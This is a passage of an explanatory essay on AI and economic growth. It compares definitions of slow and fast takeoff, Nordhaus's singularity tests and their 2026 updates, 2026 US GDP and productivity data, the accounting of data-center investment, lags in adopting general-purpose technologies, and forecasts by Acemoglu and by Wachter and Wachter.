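Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, the value Kremer found. Roodman replied that what matters is whether B is above zero, because any positive value makes growth keep rising and eventually takes output to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman is right about the long-run outcome, but the size of B still matters to a forecaster. If B were 0.25, growth would take 120 years to rise from 3 to 30 percent, and output would have to increase 10,000-fold in that time, far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's limits allow.

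### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

AI researchers have had a parallel argument about "takeoff", the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval, a definition that could be tested against economic data.

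Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would pass the test, because output would usually also have doubled over the four years ending with it. Christiano expects the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (41 percent a year).

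"Slow" is relative here. AI Impacts, a research group that has compared the definition with economic history, notes that Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and moderate if it takes months or years.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds the most powerful ones. AI that can't double output in a year might still raise it by 50 percent, and he thinks such AI will likely arrive years before AI that can double it. People who expect a fast takeoff think weaker systems will matter much less.

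Smooth acceleration of the kind Roodman describes would easily pass the test. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output takes 68 percent as long as the one before, so the four-year doubling ends about five and a half years before the one-year doubling begins. The curve passes for any B below 2, and the estimates discussed here are much lower than that.

AI could also improve steadily and still have an abrupt effect on GDP. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI produces and a part that it doesn't. If AI's part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it has little effect on total output until shortly before it takes over. One reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* tests this with numbers. Suppose AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year. The table works out that case, with human output held at 100:

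| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in what people produce completes the doubling. Total output doubles again in the fifth year. By Christiano's definition, this is a slow takeoff. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about half in the previous four years, plus any growth in human output, so takeoff would be fast.

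So even a slow takeoff by this definition may give little warning. In the table, growth is between 10 and 30 percent for only one year. Anyone watching GDP would have seen nothing unusual in year 1, though AI's output had been tripling all along. An industry's growth rate can therefore be a better early sign than its effect on the total, as cotton's was in Britain. However, the example assumes that AI can replace people in everything, and weak links would make total growth rise more slowly.

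### Whether GDP would show the change in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to using world output to measure AI's progress. He is most concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that this point could easily come before growth speeds up, though it could also come after.

Raising world output takes time even when the technology exists, because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Influencing a government or winning a war might take less time. An AI system could also be too expensive to replace ordinary workers but well worth its cost to a political faction. Governments might keep the best systems for themselves, in which case the technology would exist without raising output much.

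Kokotajlo compares this with European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A critic replied by pointing to growth in the leading countries. Britain's population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820, so growth there had sped up well before it was obvious in the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that his example was weaker than he had thought.

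His main point holds despite that concession. It implies that ordinary GDP growth is poor evidence that nothing important is happening in AI, though it doesn't make explosive growth any more or less likely. A catastrophe could even prevent the forecast explosive growth, in which case neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling would ever occur.

### Nordhaus's tests

Other economic data might show a change before total output does. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), Nordhaus tested American data for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year.

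His tests use a model with two inputs, labor and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets. The results depend mostly on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, producers can replace labor with information capital as the capital improves, so capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent and growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, labor limits growth. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10 percent more productive every year, growth accelerates for decades and then rises sharply after about 70 years. The growth rate passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent.

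| What Nordhaus tested | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Whether productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s, slower since 1970 | Negative |
| Whether capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Whether capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
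| Whether information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, but computer equipment's share had recently fallen | Positive |
| Whether official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Negative |

The last test is whether official figures greatly understated how fast computers were improving. If they did, the industries that use computers should appear to be getting more productive for no measured reason. Nordhaus found no broad pattern of this kind.

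He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods with fast-falling prices, which would give the fastest-improving industries more weight in the economy. In data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, consumers tended to do the opposite, but this lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. For information technology alone, the results were mixed.

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends into the future. He projected that capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

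The tests are better evidence about the economy at the time than about the date of a future acceleration. The projections assume that the recent pace of change will continue, but the theory being tested predicts that it will speed up. The projections would also miss a sudden change of regime. The 80 percent threshold comes from a single simulation, so it is only a rough guide.

### The tests in 2026

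Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has turned Nordhaus's approach into twelve indicators, which it updates monthly. It keeps three of his tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also omits missing productivity growth for now because no regular data on it exist.

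The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it thinks the ratio would eventually fall, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise before a singularity. Without depreciation, an economy that saves a fixed share of output settles at a ratio equal to the savings rate divided by the growth rate. With a savings rate of 20 percent, capital is 6.7 times annual output when growth is 3 percent, but two thirds of annual output when growth is 30 percent. Nordhaus measures capital by how productive it is, so his version could still rise. The ratio is therefore not much use as a warning, because its expected direction depends on how economists measure capital.

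In the July 1, 2026 edition, the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated two of the twelve indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. The lab rated growth in output and productivity as neutral.

An indicator can be rated "strong" just by continuing to rise as it did before. To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates the range of values the indicator might take if the trend had stopped in 2010. Readings in the top fifth of that range count as at least mild evidence, and those in the top twentieth count as strong. Both of the indicators rated strong had only continued their earlier rise, so neither shows that anything has sped up.

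Real interest rates, which the lab added to Nordhaus's list, could give an earlier warning than most of the others. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates before growth rose. The lab rated interest rates neutral in an earlier edition and mild in July, although in both it described them as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

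## Growth during the AI boom, to late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace of the year, as technology companies invested heavily in data centers. So far AI has affected growth mainly through spending on building and equipping these centers. There is no clear gain in productivity from the use of AI, although the data are too noisy to detect a small gain, and earlier technologies took decades to have a visible effect on productivity figures.

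### Output and productivity in 2026

The 4.3 percent comes from *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which measures American GDP and releases three estimates for each quarter. The figure is an annual rate, which shows how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose about 1.1 percent that quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, and its main series covers businesses outside farming.

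| 2026, annual rates | GDP growth, earlier estimate | GDP growth, latest estimate | Productivity growth, earlier estimate | Productivity growth, latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | | 2.1% | | 0.8% |
| Second quarter | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter | 3.4% | 4.3% | | 3.6% |

The first-quarter figures are from summer releases, and later revisions may have changed them. Over the three quarters, GDP grew about 2.9 percent a year, slightly below the 3.1 percent average since 1947 that the economist James Hamilton gives in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Even at 4.3 percent a year, output would take more than 16 years to double, whereas Christiano expects it to double in eight years at an early stage of an AI takeoff.

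The revisions are large compared with any plausible effect of AI. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, and a month later the estimate was 2.2 percent. For the third quarter, Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because BLS had revised software prices. The same spending counts as more real output if prices rose less than statisticians first thought. Deane and Cole's estimates of British growth went wrong in a similar way. The third estimate of third-quarter growth is due on December 23.

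Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, the same as its average rate since 1947, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. This is a real improvement if it holds, but it is measured from three years before ChatGPT's release. Productivity in the business sector as a whole grew faster in 2024 (3.0 percent) than in 2025 (2.2 percent), though AI investment was much larger in 2025.

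BLS published its third-quarter productivity figure before the upward revision to GDP. If the whole revision is to the output of nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and the estimate of hours doesn't change, quarterly productivity growth would rise from 3.6 to about 4.8 percent, and growth over the year from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent. BLS also revises its estimates of hours. In March, it raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, largely because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated.

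BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from September, gives business-sector figures for ten quarters beginning in early 2024. Quarterly growth ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. That makes it possible to estimate roughly how long a change in the underlying rate would take to show. Suppose the old rate is known, each quarter's deviation is independent of the last, and a change counts as visible once it is twice the standard error of the new average. Then

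quarters needed = (2 × 2 / rise in growth)²

where the rise is in percentage points. A rise of half a point would take 64 quarters, or 16 years, to detect. A rise of one point would take four years, and a rise of five points would be visible almost at once. The waiting times would be shorter if good quarters tend to be followed by weak ones, as they do when shocks fade. Still, current figures are fairly strong evidence that growth has not already risen by several points, and nearly useless for deciding whether AI has added a few tenths of a point.

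The share of business income that goes to workers fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. BLS had earlier reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter, so it must have since revised that figure upward. Nordhaus found that capital's share rose by half a percentage point a year after 2000. If workers' share fell at that pace, it would take about 40 years to reach roughly a third, the level below which AI could bring increasing returns.

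### Spending on data centers

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies build and equip data centers, which counts as investment, and other people then use the systems to produce more. The first effect comes immediately, but imports cancel much of it. GDP adds up spending and subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company imports a server for $1 million, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. Only what Americans produce for the data center adds to GDP, such as the building, the software and the work of installing the machines.

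National accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists must choose which categories to count. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes all spending above it to AI. In the Federal Reserve staff note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that such estimates get less reliable over time as other changes affect the trend. They instead add up software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. By their method, AI contributed 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth, about a third of the total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, so the contribution before that subtraction was nearly 1.2 points.

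Estimates differ mostly because of how they treat imports. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates the share of growth over the past year before subtracting them:

| What is counted | Period | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Information equipment, software and data centers, before imports (Knightley) | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50.2% of growth |
| Computers and software only, before imports (Knightley) | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth |
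| Software, data centers, power and computers, after net imports (Soto and colleagues) | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Computers and software, set against imports of computers and chips (Econbrowser) | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero |

The last row comes from Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), where the economist Menzie Chinn finds that the two items were about equal in size. He leaves out data center and power station construction, so the true contribution was probably above zero. AI hardware alone does not explain the strong third quarter. Using the first estimate, Hamilton found that the biggest change from the second quarter was in inventories, goods that companies had produced but not yet sold.

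Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment is 2 percent of GDP and grows 40 percent in a year, it adds 0.8 points to growth before subtracting imports. If it stays at the new level the following year, it adds nothing. If it then falls by half, it subtracts about 1.4 points. The boom therefore raises the level of output only for as long as the spending continues.

Capital spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so their spending would rise from about 1.3 to 2.5 percent of GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. If spending kept doubling every year and GDP grew normally, spending would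 approach a fifth of GDP by 2029, which is as much as a Western country ordinarily saves for all purposes.

Data centers also compete with other investment. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent, while housing investment fell 3.3 percent (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that AI is drawing construction workers and materials away from other projects. Investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. AI may also have raised consumer spending, which Baker attributes largely to stock market gains, so the accounting can miss effects that raise growth as well as effects that lower it.

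Baker also reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. The rise suggests that demand for AI hardware has outgrown the capacity to make it, whereas in Britain cotton goods became cheaper as output multiplied. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of a self-expanding AI workforce, growth slows sharply when an AI worker costs more to build. Soto and colleagues find that the cost of computing power from leading chips has fallen steeply over several years, but that memory is becoming a constraint. One quarter of rising prices is weak evidence about the next decade, but it shows that the supply of chips cannot expand arbitrarily fast without raising costs.

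A data center boom could still help cause a later acceleration by paying for equipment that researchers and businesses can use after the boom ends. But if chips last about three years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume in pricing them, the equipment will wear out or become obsolete much sooner than a canal or a railway. Any longer-lasting benefit would have to come from the buildings, the power supply and whatever people learn from using the machines.

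### Selling and using AI

As with cotton in Britain, what AI services add to growth is their share of GDP multiplied by their own growth rate. The table uses assumed shares, since no official statistic gives the true one:

| AI services as a share of GDP | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.5% | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
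| 2% | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |

These are upper estimates of the direct effect, because they assume that AI services don't replace other services. If a law firm stops paying contractors $1 million to review documents and spends the money on AI instead, the AI company's sales rise but GDP does not. GDP grows if the contractors find other work, or if the firm serves more clients.

AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of AI's share of GDP. Companies often report a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue extended to a full year. Run rates are unaudited, and some press reports of them rest on unnamed sources. More importantly, GDP counts value added, which is revenue minus what a company buys from others. If an AI developer rents computers from a cloud company and sells access to a software company, which sells a product to a hospital, adding up the three companies'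 revenues counts the same computing three times. Revenue from customers abroad also counts as American exports, but it does not show whether American businesses have become more productive.

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of workers used generative AI in August 2025. But Soto and colleagues note that surveys find shallow use even where adoption is widespread. A company counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its billing department around AI or has one employee who occasionally drafts letters with it.

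Experiments consistently find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. To see whether these gains raise productivity across the economy, Soto and colleagues compare three groups of industries, sorted by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time. If AI were the reason for the difference, the gap should have widened after AI arrived. So far they see little sign of the task-level gains in economy-wide productivity.

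A hypothetical example shows how a large gain in one task can have little effect on GDP growth. Suppose programmers spend 30 percent of their time writing code and AI makes that part twice as fast. They save 15 percent of their time, so they can produce about 18 percent more. If software is 2 percent of GDP, as in Jones and Tonetti's figures, GDP rises by about 0.35 percent. Spread over five years, that is 0.07 points of growth a year, which is too small to detect in quarterly data, even assuming that every extra program is worth as much to users as the earlier ones.

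The gain shrinks further if reviewing and testing the extra code takes longer than before, but less if AI can also do the reviewing or if better software raises productivity elsewhere. Soto and colleagues add that a company may have to spend heavily to connect AI to its own systems before it can automate a whole process instead of a single step.

Measurement problems may explain some of the missing productivity. When employees spend time redesigning how their company works, their wages count as a cost, but statisticians mostly don't count the new design as output. If a company with 100 employees moves five of them to this work, its measured productivity falls by about 5 percent. When the redesign later raises output, the company looks unusually productive because the investment wasn't recorded. Statisticians also infer output in many services from revenue, so a price cut can look like lower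 output if the price index misses it. These problems could hide a modest effect, but they could hardly hide growth of 10 percent a year.

### Steam, electricity and computers

*Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) makes the best historical argument for patience. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving. The paper compares steam, electricity, and information and communication technology, and finds that all three had large effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity.

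An article for the IMF (2025) summarizes his finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830. James Watt had patented his improved engine about sixty years earlier, in 1769. Robotics & Innovation's *AI does not guarantee raw deal for workers, study finds* gives a shorter delay, of up to 40 years, for the benefits of past industrial revolutions. The length of the delay depends on whether one counts from the invention, the first useful version or widespread sale, so any forecast based on an average lag is doubtful.

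University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* lists three reasons for the lag in Crafts's account. Engineers improve a new technology gradually, equipment takes time to become cheap, and companies take time to reorganize. The sector-share formula adds a fourth, since even a very useful technology adds little while few people use it. Suppose activities using a new technology begin at 0.3 percent of the economy and everything else grows 2 percent a year, with relative prices unchanged:

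| Growth of the new sector | Years until it is 10% of the economy |
|---|---|
| 8.5% a year, like British cotton after 1792 | 58 |
| 30% a year | 15 |
| Doubling every year | 5 |
| Tripling every year | 3 |

AI's lag could therefore be much shorter than steam's if its use keeps multiplying. A steam engine needed a building, a boiler and a supply of coal, whereas a company can use AI on computers and networks it already has. AI might also help with its own adoption, for example by rewriting old software to work with it. But changing how a hospital or a bank works is harder than buying a subscription, and chips and electricity are already scarce. Information technology had a shorter lag than steam and electricity, which may be part of a trend, but three cases are too few to show one.

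Crafts also argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than a burst of fast productivity growth. In his account, this new method raised technological progress in the long run, which fits the late rise in British productivity growth. He suggests that AI could become the basis for a fourth industrial revolution because it may raise the productivity of research.

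If he is right, the first signs will not appear in the productivity of most businesses. Research is a small part of the economy, and a discovery raises output only after someone has developed and sold a product based on it. AI could be changing how people invent things while GDP grows 2 or 3 percent a year. An observer in 1820 with perfect figures for British productivity would have had little reason to expect the growth that came after 1856.

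Weak figures are therefore poor evidence against a later acceleration, but they aren't evidence for one. Crafts's cases are all technologies that eventually succeeded. Many others had weak effects at first and never had strong ones, and studies of lags tend to leave them out. The strength of the evidence against an acceleration depends on how much more likely weak figures are if none is coming. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the chance of seeing figures like today's is 80 percent if AI will later transform growth and 95 percent if it won't. Someone who began by giving a transformation a 50 percent probability should then lower it only to about 46 percent. Someone who expected AI to act quickly should lower the probability by more.

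The lag argument also needs a limit, or people could use it to explain away weak figures indefinitely. Soto and colleagues propose some signs that should appear before a general rise in productivity, including a widening gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. If AI use becomes extensive and the gap still doesn't widen for several years, it will be much harder to believe that the figures are weak because companies are slow to adapt.

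### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

One of the lowest well-known estimates is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he calculates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The method is a multiplication:

rise in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He estimates that companies will find it profitable to use AI for just under 5 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, and will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent.

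The formula is sound for small changes, and the low result comes from the inputs. If AI affected 25 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent of their cost, TFP would rise 7.5 percent in ten years, about 0.7 points a year. The original inputs reflect what early AI tools could do, so they are probably too low for systems that can complete long tasks on their own. The calculation also leaves out faster research, the most important effect in Crafts's argument. That omission may be reasonable over ten years, but the low result is not a reason to expect small effects over fifty years.

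Wachter and Wachter get much higher figures by a different method. They start from how much the large technology firms invest and work out what growth would justify it, since the firms risk bankruptcy if their profits don't rise accordingly. In their model, AI productivity rises in rare booms. For the model to match investment projected through 2027, a boom has to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They then assume that such a boom has a 50 percent chance of happening in each year of a two-year window.

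Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and AI ends up as 8 to 39 percent of the economy. Assuming ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and four or five years remaining, total growth is about 3 percent a year in the lowest scenario and about 11 to 14 percent in the highest. They put expected long-run growth at about 7 percent, with substantial risk. An expected value that high can come from a small chance of very fast growth. For example, an 80 percent chance of 3 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of 23 percent growth give an expected value of 7 percent, though the most likely outcome is 3 percent.

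The first step is the weak point, because investment reflects the hopes of companies and their investors, who may be wrong or may spend because they fear falling behind a competitor. Wachter and Wachter also assumed the 50 percent probability, choosing it to make the scenarios cover the range of industry forecasts. The result is therefore not independent evidence that those forecasts are right.

The forecasts look less contradictory once their horizons are next to each other:

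| Forecast | Horizon | Growth | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | About 0.07 points a year extra, TFP only | Few tasks worth automating, modest savings |
| Wachter and Wachter, lowest | To 2030 | About 3% a year in total | Investment reflects future productivity |
| Wachter and Wachter, highest | To 2030 | About 11 to 14% a year in total | The same, with larger productivity gains |
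| Jones and Tonetti, slower version | 2075 | 2.5% a year | Machines improve as they have since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | 2040 | 9.6% a year | All machines improve as fast as computers |
| Bayesian Investor | By 2040 | At least 30% a year | Early and nearly complete automation |

*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) quotes the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson on the potential for "massive productivity gains". That description fits almost every row except the first, so words like "massive" don't help much in comparing forecasts.

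In Wachter and Wachter's model, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even though expected growth is 7 percent. Growth is so uncertain that people still want safe savings in case the boom fails. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises more, by about 3 points. Stanford Digital Economy Lab watches interest rates as a possible early warning, but if the model is roughly correct, small changes in them cannot show whether investors expect explosive growth. The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose about one point in the year to October 2026. Baker reports that most observers attribute most of the rise to AI spending, though he is not sure they are right.

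GDP data will resolve some of these disagreements much sooner than others. Growth of 11 percent would be obvious within a quarter or two, so Wachter and Wachter's highest scenario will soon be confirmed or ruled out. Their lowest scenario adds about one point a year, which would take around four years to distinguish from no effect, by the earlier calculation. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be undetectable in GDP for centuries, so testing his estimate requires checking the share of tasks and the cost savings directly.
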